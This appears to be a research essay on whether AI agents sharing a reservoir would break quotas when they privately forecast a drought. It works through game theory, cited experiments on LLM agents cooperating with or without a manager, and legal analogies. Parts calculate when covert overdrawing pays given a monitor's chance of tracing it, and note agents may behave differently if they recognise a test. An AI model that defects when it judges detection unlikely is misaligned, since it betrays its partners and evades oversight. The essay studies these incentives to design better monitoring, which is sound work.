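Suppose the northern agent gets 3 a month from cooperating. If it defects, it gets 5 for one month and then, as punishment, 1 in every month after that. The discount factor is 0.8. Each month there is a 10 percent chance that a shock arrives the following month and ends cooperation for good, after which the agent gets 1 a month whether or not it ever defected.

If no shock comes next month, an agent that has kept its quota gets 2 more that month than one under punishment. It goes on getting 2 more in every later month that cooperation survives. Each of those later months counts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the one before, so in today's terms the whole stream is worth

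0.8 × 2 / (1 − 0.72) = 5.714

Now give the agent a single forecast that the shock will come next month with probability q. Overdrawing today gains it 5 − 3 = 2. The expected loss is 5.714(1 − q), because if the shock comes the agent loses the cooperation anyway. Defection therefore pays when

2 > 5.714(1 − q), or q > 0.65

At the base rate of 10 percent for a shock, the expected loss from overdrawing is 5.14, so the agent does better by keeping to its quota. After an alarm that puts the chance at 82 percent, the expected loss falls to 1.03 and overdrawing leaves the agent 0.97 better off, even though the agreement and the payoffs haven't changed.

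So far we have assumed that the southern agent and the authority always trace the overdraw. Suppose instead that they trace it only some of the time, and that the agent that overdrew loses nothing when they fail. Its expected loss is then the earlier figure multiplied by the chance that they trace the overdraw.

| Chance that the shock comes next month | Expected loss if tracing is certain | Defection pays if the chance of tracing is below |
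|---|---|---|
| 2% (no alarm) | 5.60 | 36% |
| 10% (base rate) | 5.14 | 39% |
| 30% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 65% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 82% (alarm) | 1.03 | Pays even if tracing is certain |

A 30 percent forecast of severe drought isn't enough on its own to make defection pay, but it is enough if the chance of tracing the defection falls below one half. The chance could fall that low if the alternative to a severe drought is a mild dry spell, because the agreement would survive but the water level would be hard to interpret. The chance of tracing matters only if the agreement survives, since in this example there is nothing left to take from the agent once the agreement ends.

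A fine that the authority could still collect after the drought would change that. After an 82 percent alarm, a fine worth just under 1 would cancel the profit from overdrawing if it were certain to be imposed. If the authority had only an even chance of tracing the breach, the fine would have to be worth about 3.

If the agent is sure that cooperation will survive next month and that the others will trace a breach, a higher price for water makes defection pay by itself only if it raises the one-off gain from 2 to more than 5.71.

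### How far the simplifications matter

The biggest simplification is that the agent gets only one forecast and afterwards knows only the base rate. An agent with a permanent alarm has another reason to wait, because cooperating now may let it exploit a later alarm. With the alarm from the earlier example, which sounds in one month in ten, this raises the threshold only from 0.65 to 0.67, so the agent would still overdraw at 0.82.

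The assumption that a shock ends cooperation permanently matters much more. Suppose the quotas lapse for three months and then return, but an agent that cheated never gets the agreement back. Even if the drought is certain, an agent that overdraws now gains 2 but loses 3.4. With these payoffs, the lapse would have to last at least six months before a perfect forecast made a traceable breach worthwhile. If the agreement will soon return, cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the drought hides what the agent did.

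In the example, the monthly payoffs also stay fixed, and the southern agent continues as before until it discovers a breach. If it knows about the alarm, it might change its behavior before then.

### When the partner expects defection

Suppose both agents know for certain that a drought will end the agreement in June. May is then the last month they can cooperate, and neither has anything to lose by overdrawing, so both do. Once each expects this, neither can deter the other from overdrawing in April by threatening to stop cooperating in May. The same reasoning applies to March and every earlier month. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse of cooperation unravelling.

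An agreement can hold even when one agent expects the other to break it sometimes. Suppose the southern agent gets 0 in any month when it keeps its quota and the northern agent overdraws. The southern agent knows that the northern agent has an alarm and will overdraw whenever it sounds, but only the northern agent can hear it. Relative to permanent punishment, the agreement is still worth 5.77 to the southern agent, while defecting immediately would be worth only 3.6, so it keeps its quota. If the northern agent had no alarm, the agreement would be worth 7.14 to each of them. The alarm raises the northern agent's value to 7.47, so the southern agent loses about four times as much as the northern agent gains.

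If the southern agent learns that the alarm has sounded, it will expect an overdraw that month and have good reason to overdraw as well. Each agent's decision therefore depends heavily on what it knows about the other's information.

Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies this problem with two partners who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. In every period, each partner can do some work that lowers its own payoff by k and raises the other's by a larger amount, b. Each sees everything the other has done, and the game ends when either one leaves.

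Suppose first that the dates are independent and that each partner has a constant chance s of staying for another period. Under the rule "work until somebody shirks", both can keep working until one of them reaches its last period if and only if s² ≥ k/b. The same condition would apply if neither knew its own date. A partner with two periods left expects the other to stay longer, and so to keep working if it sees no shirking. It therefore works now so that it can shirk in its own last period and still benefit from the other's work.

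Now let the two dates coincide with probability α and otherwise be independent. The simple rule works for some value of s only if

α < (b − k) / (b + k)

If the benefit is three times the cost, the limit is one half. Above that limit, a partner near its own date thinks the other is probably about to shirk too, and backward induction applies again.

Salmi's main result is that a more complicated strategy can still sustain cooperation for any α below 1. Each partner always works until their own leaving date is fairly close, then starts to shirk at random. Each time one of them works, the other becomes more confident that they don't share a leaving date. If the partners are likely to stay long enough, their average payoff can get as close as one likes to the payoff from full cooperation. For convenience, the proof leaves out a few specific values of α.

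In a variant of the model that is closer to a drought, one common event ends the game, and each partner independently either learns its date, with probability α, or learns nothing. The benefit is again three times the cost. Under Salmi's equations, informed partners begin to shirk at random four periods before the last one when α is 90 percent, and eight periods before it when α is 99 percent. Even a small chance that the other partner doesn't know the date can therefore keep cooperation from collapsing until near the end.

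Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) showed that cooperation is possible if each player thinks the other may overestimate the length of the game, provided that players discount the future only a little and enough time remains. *Cooperation In Repeated Games* (Neyman, 1999) proved that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can be enough to make cooperation possible.

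These results show that a foreseeable end need not destroy cooperation from the start, but they don't show that an informed agent will behave well to the end. With independent dates, Salmi's partners still shirk in their last period, and the northern agent's overdraw in May is the same kind of breach.

The partners in Salmi's model also see each other's actions perfectly, which the districts don't. Salmi warns that the result may fail if the partners' dates become more closely aligned over time, or if they learn each other's dates by waiting. Droughts may well work like this, because the southern agent and the authority will both see the river falling as June approaches.

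### What the argument assumes about the agent and the agreement

The payoffs assume that the agent wants the extra water. An AI agent has no crops, and its developers may have trained it to keep agreements even when it would benefit from breaking them. In the worked example, a reluctance to cheat that lowered the agent's payoff from defecting by 1 would be enough to stop it after an 82 percent alarm. But the northern district may prefer an agent that brings in more water and may replace one that doesn't. The calculation can show when defection would be advantageous without showing that a particular agent would defect. The field evidence so far concerns firms, ships' crews and government agencies, not AI agents.

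The agent must also trust its forecast. If it has seen only a few droughts, it might not know whether its 82 percent is reliable, and caution would then favour keeping to the quota. But if the true chance of a shock were 50 percent, an overconfident agent would still overdraw after an alarm, losing 0.86 on average and leaving the southern district short of water.

Real cartels can often adapt their agreements, though the argument so far assumes they can't. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) surveyed research on cartels and concluded that cheating only occasionally breaks them up. The entry of new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement to new conditions are bigger problems, and flexible cartels are more likely to survive. In their 2011 study, cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up. This is a strong objection to treating every drought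 as the end of the agreement. A drought plan would give the northern agent something to lose in June, if a breach in May meant losing its place in the plan. But if the plan took effect only when the authority noticed the drought, the agent could still act alone on its forecast in the weeks before that.

Finally, the agent has to estimate its chance of escaping blame, which may be harder than forecasting the weather. After a 30 percent forecast, an agent that puts the chance of tracing at 40 percent will overdraw, because it expects to gain 2 and lose 1.6. If the true chance is 60 percent, the expected loss is 2.4, so overdrawing is a mistake. A monitor that kept its investigation methods private would make such misjudgments more likely, but this would deter the agent only if it overestimated its chance of being caught.

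## Experiments on cooperation before an expected change

An agent might not defect just before a drought even if it would profit from doing so. The best evidence on what people and AI agents do comes from games in which the players know that the game will end soon or that conditions may soon get worse. In nearly all of these games, every player gets the same notice, so the results can show whether players exploit a foreseeable change but rarely whether they exploit someone else's ignorance of it.

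### When people know the end is near

Cooperation usually drops in the last rounds of a game of known length. Players may stop cooperating because they have no future cooperation left to protect, or because they expect their partners to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to separate these reasons. They recruited 180 people to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each person played one game with one partner, and after every round the game had a 60 percent chance of continuing.

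One player opened each round and the other responded. In the main version, which 60 people played, each player made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. The responder also chose separate replies to cooperation and to defection. Players cooperated 48 percent of the time if the game was going to continue and 15 percent if it was ending. In two control versions, players learned before each round whether it was the last, and cooperation fell less, from 39 to 25 percent in one and from 42 to 20 percent in the other.

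The responders are the most informative, because their choices don't depend on guessing what the partner will do. When the opener had cooperated, 48 percent of responders cooperated in return if the game was continuing, but only 21 percent did so in the last round. A third of the responders' strategies were to return cooperation only while the game continued, 6 percent were to return it in the last round as well, and 44 percent were to always defect. Last-round responders whose opener had cooperated were in much the same position as the northern agent in May, because their partner was keeping the agreement and there were no later rounds in which they could face consequences for breaking it.

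The comparison has limits. Players knew only about the current round, so they had no time to prepare or to defect several rounds early, and their partners always saw what they had done. The 60 percent chance that the game would continue was also slightly below the 61 percent at which self-interest alone could have sustained cooperation. Reuben and Suetens chose 60 percent to match the motives in games of fixed length.

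Experiments comparing known and uncertain end dates have more mixed results. In studies that Reuben and Suetens review, beginners cooperated about equally often under both, and a difference appeared only as they gained experience. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict their partners' actions in games of eight rounds and in games with an uncertain end. The predictions were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game.

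Bigoni, Casari and colleagues found that when people could change their actions almost continuously, they sustained cooperation more easily with a fixed end than with a random one, the opposite of the usual pattern. With experience, players also waited longer to defect near the end. A likely reason is that defectors have little time to profit when their partners can respond within moments. If so, the river authority's monthly readings give an agent more opportunity to profit from defecting early than continuous readings would.

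People may also act on private guesses about when a game will end. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, some people playing against robots defected after cooperating, perhaps to "snipe" a last gain before the game stopped. They had little reason to worry that a robot would guess the end first. But a defection that looks like sniping could also be a mistake.

### When the game may get worse

A drought is more likely to change the payoffs than to end the game. *Cooperation in stochastic games* (Kloosterman, 2019) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs can change at random, so a player's willingness to cooperate now should depend on what it expects later.

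In *Human Behavior patterns in the Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chalioti and Hunmna (2025) use a simple game of this kind with two sets of payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 62 points under the richer set and 32 under the poorer one. Under both, mutual defection gives each player 24 points, and a player who defects on a cooperating partner gains an extra 20. A random draw sets the payoffs for the first round, and a second draw sets them for all later rounds.

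Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.6. The players can then sustain cooperation under the richer payoffs but not under the poorer ones. Cooperating in the opening round protects 62 − 24 = 38 points in each later round, but only if the richer payoffs come up. If p is the chance of the poorer payoffs, cooperation can hold in the opening round when

(1 − p) × 38 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20

which works out at p ≤ 0.65. The limit is the same whichever payoffs apply in the opening round, because the gain from cheating is 20 under both.

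Kloosterman found that, once people had enough experience, they cooperated more in the versions where beliefs about the future favoured cooperation. This supports the idea that a pessimistic forecast weakens an agreement before anything has gone wrong. But people also kept cooperating after the payoffs became such that self-interest could no longer sustain cooperation, and they responded to each other's past behaviour more than the theory predicts. Two districts that have cooperated in the past may therefore keep cooperating through a month in which they could gain by cheating.

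Chalioti and Hunmna replaced the human player with a program that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation and revises those estimates by trial and error. They trained it in 15 cycles of 20 matches against randomly chosen strategies. In the opening round, the program still mostly cooperated at most values of p, though majorities for defection became more common when p was high. As p rose, it switched from cooperation to defection after the opening round more often, perhaps partly because the poorer payoffs came up more often. The program reacted to bad conditions more clearly than it anticipated them.

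### Language models near a known last round

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in a repeated market game where each agent chooses a quantity. Each unit is worth less as their combined quantity grows. If the agents consider only their own payoffs, each chooses 5 and earns 25 a round. If both hold back to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. As in a cartel, this may leave outsiders worse off.

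Without communicating, the two agents lowered their quantities from 5 to 3.75 by the fifth round. In round six, the experimenters made one agent's partner defect. The agent retaliated by raising its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the partner made a large concession. In round nine, with one round to go, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5. If its partner stays at 3.75, this raises the agent's payoff to about 30.4 and cuts the partner's to 25.3. In the last round, an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to a partner choosing 4.5.

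The increase in round nine looks like early defection, because the agent moved while its partner could still respond. Yao and colleagues say the agents' concern for each other declines steadily as the rounds run out, but their figures fit a late drop better. With ten rounds, their formula puts an agent's weight on its partner's payoff at no more than 0.6 in round five and no more than 0.2 in round nine. The observed weights were 1.0 and 0.6.

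This is suggestive evidence from one model family, and the paper does not report how many runs showed the late drop. Both agents also knew the end date, so the first to move may have been trying to get ahead of its partner. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play became unstable and depended heavily on the model. In games with more than two agents, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's choices but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was enough to work out their own payoffs. Agents sharing an unmetered reservoir would also see only the total, so they might fail to cooperate long before any drought.

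### Sellers that see demand before setting prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers in a market like Rotemberg and Saloner's, where sellers see current demand before setting prices. Demand is high in a random half of the periods and low in the rest, and the sellers see each other's prices after setting their own. Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and examined what the sellers did once their strategies had settled.

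With a discount factor of 0.96, the sellers charged one constant price in 49 percent of sessions. That price averaged 2.66 and earned them 81 percent of the monopoly profit. The monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. Ye then forced one seller to undercut by the smallest possible step. Undercutting was usually unprofitable, but it was profitable more often when demand was high (31 percent of the time) than when it was low (17 percent), as the theory predicts.

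Rotemberg and Saloner predicted that in a large boom, sellers would cut prices enough to remove the temptation to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.76, this pattern was the most common result. In 49 percent of sessions, both sellers charged less when demand was high (1.05 on average) than when it was low (2.11). However, undercutting these prices was still profitable about 55 percent of the time, so fear of punishment can't be the whole reason the pattern lasted.

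Ye also let only one of the sellers see demand. Each seller's average profit per period under the most common pricing pattern was:

| | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both see demand | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| Only one sees demand | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither sees demand | 7.02 | 3.63 |

The informed seller earned no more than its uninformed rival. If it changed its price with demand, the rival took the change for cheating and retaliated, so it charged the same low price whether demand was high or low. With the lower discount factor, it would have earned nearly twice as much if neither seller had seen demand. Customers gained from the low prices.

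This is a useful warning against assuming that better information is always an advantage, but it depends on the rival seeing every price. An agent that overdraws from an unmetered reservoir doesn't expose itself in the same way. Ye's sellers also learned about a shock only when it arrived, and they couldn't use high demand in one period to predict demand in the next. The simulation therefore tests only whether a shock that raises the gain from cheating leads to cheating, not whether an agent defects because it expects the agreement to end or the evidence to disappear. The sellers also needed more than two million periods on average to settle on a strategy, far more practice than any agent could get with real droughts.

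### What agents do under weaker oversight

An agent that would cooperate with nobody watching gains little from a forecast that its monitor lacks. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often six language models cooperate without a monitor. Five copies of a model each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pool. The pool grows by 60 percent and the five split it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.32 of each token it puts in.

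Seyedin and colleagues count an agent as cooperating in any round when it contributes something. They ran the version with no manager and no communication twice, in separate experiments, and they also ran one in which the agents could talk but still had no manager:

| Model | No manager, no talking | Same conditions, another experiment | No manager, talking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
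| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% |

The figures for Gemini and DeepSeek changed by more than 30 points between experiments with the same conditions. Seyedin and colleagues ran about five trials per condition and gave no estimate of the variance, so only the largest differences between models mean much. The measure is also lenient, since Claude scored 100 percent in the first column with an average contribution of ten tokens out of 20.

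The threat of punishment explains much less of the improvement than the paper's headline comparison suggests, because the groups with a manager could also talk. Grok went from 16 to 100 percent once a manager could punish it, but talking alone had already brought it to 95 percent. Qwen reached 56 to 76 percent with a manager and 62 percent when it could talk without one.

Reducing the visibility of punishment had a small effect on honesty. When everyone could see whom the manager punished, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions by more than the paper's margin for error. When agents could see that they had lost tokens but not who had taken them or why, these three models broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21 percent of its promises in both cases. The manager still saw every contribution in all of these versions,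 so the results don't show what agents do when the monitor can't see their contributions.

Removing the manager from groups of mixed models comes closer to that. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by only half a percentage point in the mixture that excluded Qwen, but by 9 to 19.5 points in the other five. In groups containing both Qwen and Grok, these two models drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. They may have been anticipating the end or responding to earlier free-riding, but two trials per mixture are too few to tell.

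### An experiment that warns only one side

None of these experiments gives an agent a warning of a shock that its monitor lacks, and we found no other that does. A suitable experiment would need four versions of the reservoir game, one for each combination of warned or unwarned agent and warned or unwarned monitor. The experimenter would record every draw, while the monitor would see only the water level. The main measure would be how often the northern agent exceeds its quota between the time of the warning and the drought.

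Suppose it did so in these shares of runs (the figures are invented):

| | Monitor not warned | Monitor warned |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not warned | 5% | 5% |
| Agent warned | 30% | 10% |

Warning the agent about the drought increases quota-breaking by 25 points when the monitor is not warned and by five points when it is. Both increases would count as early defection, because the agent breaks its quota in response to a forecast. The 20-point difference between them depends on the agent's forecasting advantage. If the two increases were equal, the agent would be responding to the expected drought itself, perhaps because it had less to gain from future cooperation, and sharing the forecast with the monitor would do little good.

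The agent would need to know whether the monitor had received the warning, so that it could take the monitor's ignorance into account. Its partner should be a simple program that gets no warning and keeps to its quota. Otherwise the agent might overdraw only because it expected its partner to do so, which is how unravelling starts. The rules should also let the agent fill an emergency tank openly, so that a cautious agent could prepare without breaching its quota. Some of the warnings should be false, as some of the northern agent's alarms were. Breaches after false warnings should also count, because the agent decided before it could know whether the warning was true.

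The experiment would need nearly 80 independent runs of each version, or a little over 300 in all, to detect a 20-point difference like the one in the table with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level. The hierarchical games had far fewer runs, with two to five trials per condition, but 300 is a modest number for software agents.

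## Telling preparation from early defection

Suppose the reservoir ends May five units down after a month of normal inflow, and a drought begins in June. When the authority asks about the missing water, the northern agent answers that conditions changed. The pumping came before the drought, so the agent's real excuse is that it pumped because it expected conditions to change.

That excuse needs separate evidence. Rain gauges can confirm a drought, but not that the agent had forecast it in May or pumped because of that forecast. The amount pumped also matters. If the agent expected the authority to cut June's quota from ten units to six, storing four extra units would cover the gap, but storing twelve would be hard to explain as preparation. A forecast log, a time-stamped record of the agent's predictions, would show what it expected and when, though not why it acted.

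Early positioning is any action an agent takes before a shock because it has forecast one. Honest preparation and defection both fit that description, so timing alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Four tests and four hard cases

A monitor might call early positioning defection because it broke a rule in force at the time, because the agent gained from the other parties' loss, or because the agent kept its forecast to itself. It might also ask whether the agent would have done the same if the monitor had known what the agent knew. These tests give different answers in awkward cases:

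| What the northern agent does | Broke a rule at the time? | Gained from others' loss? | Hid its forecast? | Same act if the authority had known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills its tanks within quota | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the quota stayed the same |
| Exceeds its quota and announces why | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signs contracts in May that force a breach in June | Not until June | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
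| Exceeds its quota on a lucky guess | Yes | Yes | It had none | Probably not |

Suppose the agent usually draws seven of its ten units, but in May it draws all ten and stores the extra three. This may harm the southern district, because the reservoir enters the drought three units lower than it otherwise would. But a test based only on harm would count this as defection, even though the districts had agreed that the agent could take that water.

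The test of what the agent would have done is fairer if the rules stay as they were, because an authority that knew about the drought might have cut the quotas, and the agent couldn't then have drawn ten units. The question is then whether the agent would still have filled its tanks with the authority watching. If it would, this is legitimate adaptation. If the result is bad for the south, the districts have a reason to change the quota but not to punish the agent.

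An agent that draws 14 units and openly says it expects a drought may still be defecting. If it is confident enough that the drought will end the agreement, as it was after the alarm in the earlier worked example, it has nothing to lose by overdrawing openly. Openness therefore doesn't turn a breach into legitimate adaptation, but it can give the others time to respond. The authority needs three weeks to prepare, so an agent that gives four weeks' warning is in effect asking permission, which the authority can refuse. If the agent announces the draw only on the morning it pumps, the authority has no chance to refuse.

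Early defection through contracts is harder to catch. Suppose the northern farms will need the agent's whole quota in June, and in May the agent also promises four units of June water to a cannery. Signing the contract breaks no rule. In June the agent must fail to supply the farms, fail to supply the cannery or overdraw, and it overdraws and blames the drought. A monitor that checks only for broken rules will not notice until June, when the breach looks like an emergency, although it resulted from the agent's decision in May to make a promise it could keep only by breaking the agreement.

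Suppose the agent has no alarm, only the 10 percent base rate, and overdraws in May on a guess. A drought follows and hides the breach. This was a poor bet on the worked example's figures if the others were likely to trace it. It is still defection, but the agent had no forecasting advantage, so a better-informed authority would not have reduced its motive. An innocent agent can also look guilty if it happens to fill its tanks, within quota, just before a drought. The authority would have to compare many such decisions to tell foresight from chance.

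The rule test is the easiest to apply, and together with the test of gain at others' expense, it matches the definition of defection. Its main weakness is that it misses cases like the cannery contract. The districts can catch more of these cases by forbidding any commitment that an agent could meet only by exceeding its quota.

Secrecy and the hypothetical test work better as evidence of intent than as definitions. An agent might keep quiet about a weak forecast to avoid a false alarm, or because nobody asked. An investigator can't find out what a human manager would have done if his supervisor had known, but can rerun the May decision with a software agent after telling it that the authority has seen the forecast. The result is informative only if the agent doesn't recognise the rerun as a test.

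### Power plants that fail when prices are high

An announced reason is weak evidence of good faith if nobody can check it. The best evidence for this comes from studies of electricity markets. A company that owns several power plants can profit by taking one offline, because the others then sell their power at a higher price. If it calls the outage a technical failure, regulators will struggle to prove otherwise. The findings concern the incentive to withhold power and how to detect withholding. People ran the companies in these studies, so AI agents may behave differently.

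*Strategic withholding through production failures* (Fogelberg and Lazarczyk, 2014) gives a simple example that ignores running costs. A company with ten 100-megawatt units earns €36,000 an hour when the price is €36 per megawatt-hour. If it shuts one unit, it earns the same once the price reaches €40. Day-to-day price changes in the paper's data had a standard deviation of €5.51, so a €4 rise is not unusual.

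The study covered Sweden over the 731 days of 2011 and 2012. Companies in the Nordic market must publish any outage that exceeds 100 megawatts and lasts more than an hour. During those two years, they issued 1,327 messages about failures affecting Sweden, of which 464 reported new failures and the rest were updates. The market sets each day's prices at about one o'clock the day before, so a failure today is too late to change today's price but may raise tomorrow's. Prices also tend to persist, so a company that sees a high price today has some reason to expect that a failure today will be profitable tomorrow.

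Prices and failures might rise together for reasons unrelated to strategy, so Fogelberg and Lazarczyk used only the variation in price that temperature predicts. Cold weather raises demand, and so the price, but engineers build Nordic plants to withstand normal winters. A 1 percent rise in price was associated with about 0.16 percent more failure messages from oil plants and 0.13 percent more from gas plants. There was no significant effect for nuclear or hydro plants. These plants are cheap to run and make their largest profits when prices are high, so their owners have little reason to shut them down then.

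Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2019) later published a revised version of the study, which added rainfall and snowfall to temperature as stand-ins for price. In their summary, they estimate that a one-euro price rise leads to 6.3 percent more failure reports for oil and 5.2 percent more for gas. These figures use a different scale from the earlier ones, so they don't show that the effect grew.

The strongest innocent explanation is that oil and gas plants run mostly when demand is high, and a plant that is switched off can't break down. Oil plants sent 56 failure messages in the 333 days of the heating season and 19 in the other 398 days, so the daily rate was about three and a half times as high in the heating season. For gas plants, it was 1.7 times as high. The 2014 analysis controls for total market production in broad bands, but that doesn't show whether a particular oil plant was running.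 High prices may also lead companies to run their machines too hard.

Fogelberg and Lazarczyk also suspected that companies prolong real failures when prices are high. At gas plants, price had more effect on updates than on new failures (0.108 against 0.058), but at oil plants the effects were almost the same (0.105 against 0.099). Frequent updates can mean that a repair is slow, or that a company reports more diligently when an outage matters more to the market.

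In a similar study, *Strategic capacity withholding through failures in the German-Austrian electricity market*, Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath (2017) sorted failures into strategic and non-strategic ones. They studied marginal plants, which run only when cheaper ones can't meet demand. Higher prices were associated with more unusable capacity at these plants, but only from failures classed as strategic. If running the plants hard fully explained this, we would expect the other failures to increase too. The finding depends on how accurately the failures were sorted, but it makes the innocent explanation less likely. Bergler and colleagues recommend that public authorities monitor such failures more closely.

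None of this would let a regulator identify which outages were false. An agent that announces a breach should therefore have to give its reason, along with evidence that can be checked, such as the forecast and the data behind it.

### How contract law treats foreseeable events

Courts have long had to judge people who break a promise and blame events. The doctrine of force majeure frees a party from paying damages when an outside event stops it from performing a contract. Under the model rules for commercial contracts drafted by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute, the party must prove that the event was beyond its control. The party must also prove that it couldn't reasonably have been expected to take the event into account when it made the contract, or to avoid or overcome the event or its effects.

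The 1980 United Nations convention on international sales uses almost the same words. The French Civil Code, as translated by French Business Law, also refers to what a party could reasonably have foreseen when the parties made the contract.

In American sales law, the New Hampshire General Court's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* excuses a seller when an event makes performance impracticable and the contract rested on the basic assumption that the event wouldn't happen. Under the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version, the excuse doesn't apply if the event was "sufficiently foreshadowed" at the time of contracting to count as an ordinary business risk. A local crop failure that causes a severe shortage can excuse a seller, but a rise in costs alone can't.

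The line is often strict. UNIDROIT gives the example of a manufacturer that agrees to supply a power station with uranium for ten years at a fixed price. After five years, speculators corner the market and the price rises tenfold. The manufacturer must still deliver, because it could have foreseen that risk when it signed. In one case under the UN convention, heavy rain damaged the tomato crop in the seller's country and prices rose. The court held the seller to the contract because some of the crop had survived.

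Under all of these rules, foreseeability depends on what a party could have expected at the time of the agreement. Suppose the districts made their agreement in January. If the northern agent first saw signs of the drought in April, its forecast doesn't rule out an excuse. If it saw them in January, it accepted its quota when it could already foresee the drought.

A skilled forecaster may face a stricter standard. UNCITRAL (2016), the UN commission on international trade law, describes a French case in which a buyer's own customer sharply cut the price it would pay. The court refused to exempt the buyer from its contract, partly because a professional with experience of international markets should have negotiated protection against such a change. By the same reasoning, an agent with excellent forecasting tools could claim surprise less often than an official with a water gauge.

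Even a valid excuse for June wouldn't cover the pumping in May. Under the UN convention, the exemption lasts only while the impediment exists, and the impediment must have caused the failure to perform. A forecast of an impediment meets neither condition. The cannery contract wouldn't excuse the pumping either, because the agent's own promise created the conflict. In a comparable UNIDROIT example, a builder who deliberately suspends work on a factory to take a more profitable job can't rely on a clause that caps what it owes for delay.

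Foresight does create a duty to warn. Under both UNIDROIT's rules and the UN convention, a party that can't perform must tell the other side within a reasonable time after it "knew or ought to have known" of the impediment, or owe damages for any loss its silence causes. By analogy, an agent that expected in April to miss a June obligation and said nothing would owe the southern district for the crops that a timely warning could have saved.

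UNCITRAL's tally of cases under the convention suggests how demanding these conditions are. Sellers won an exemption in five cases and lost in at least 27, while buyers won four and lost at least 14. The tally covers only disputes that people chose to fight, so it doesn't measure how often an honest excuse succeeds. Placing the burden of proof on the party that wants the excuse suits the reservoir well, because the northern agent holds the forecast and knows why it pumped. An agent with a valid excuse still shouldn't get priority for the water. The American comment requires an excused seller to deliver what it still can and to share it fairly among its customers.

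### Plans fixed before the information arrives

American securities law avoids some of the argument about motive. Rule 10b5-1 concerns people who trade on important information that the public lacks, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. They trade "on the basis of" that information if they are aware of it when they trade, whether or not it was their reason for trading. The text in force in June 2026 is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*.

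People who arranged the trade before they learned the information have a defence. The arrangement must be a binding contract, an instruction to someone else or a written plan. It must set the amount, price and date of each trade, or include a formula or computer program that does. Or it can leave those decisions to someone who doesn't have the information, as long as the person who made the plan keeps no influence over the decisions. People who use the defence must act in good faith, follow the plan and not enter into a hedging trade that changes its effect. Changing the amount, price or timing ends the old plan and starts a new one.

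After adopting a new plan, a company's directors and officers can't trade for 90 days or until two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other people must wait 30 days, but the company itself has no set waiting period. Directors and officers must also certify that they have no inside information when they adopt a written plan.

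The prosecution of Terren Peizer, former chief executive of the health care company Ontrak, shows why the wait matters. According to the Justice Department, he adopted two trading plans while aware of a serious risk that Ontrak would lose its largest customer. Regulators alleged that he set up the second within minutes of hearing from the company's chief negotiator that the customer would probably leave (Willkie 2026). The customer left six days later, and the shares fell by more than 44 percent. A wait of at least 90 days would have prevented any sales under that plan before the news.

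A jury convicted Peizer in June 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison a year later. President Trump pardoned him in January 2026, and King & Spalding (2026), which defended him, reports that it secured a complete dismissal of the case that March.

The river authority could ask each agent to file a storage plan in the same way. In January, the northern agent might commit to storing three extra units in April if the snow in the hills is below a certain depth on 1 March, and none otherwise. The agent would then have to justify only pumping that departed from the plan.

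For this to work, the waiting period must be longer than the agent's lead time. Suppose the agent can see a drought eight weeks ahead. With a 30-day wait, it could adopt a plan as soon as it saw the drought coming and still have nearly four weeks to pump. A 90-day wait would prevent that.

The analogy is imperfect because an executive either has heard about the lost customer or hasn't, whereas an agent that forecasts all the time always has some estimate for June. The authority would have to choose a cut-off, for instance by accepting only plans that the agent adopts while its estimate is close to the 10 percent base rate. A fixed plan also stops the agent from using better forecasts that arrive later, which could be harmful in a severe drought. Tying the plan to public measurements, such as snow depth, recovers part of the benefit of later forecasts.

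Rule 10b5-1 applies to people who owe somebody a duty of trust or confidence. An analyst who works out from public data that a company is in trouble can normally trade on that conclusion. A northern agent that relies on its own sensors and models looks more like the analyst than like Peizer, unless the districts' agreement obliges it to share what it learns.

### Whether agents should have to disclose their forecasts

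The legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave the best-known argument against a general duty to disclose in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). Acquiring information often costs money, and people who must share what they learn before making a deal lose the profit that would have repaid them, so fewer will look for it. Kronman therefore distinguishes information that people deliberately pay to acquire, as a securities analyst does, from information they come across by accident, such as a remark overheard on a bus. Courts can require people to disclose the accidental kind without discouraging anyone from looking.

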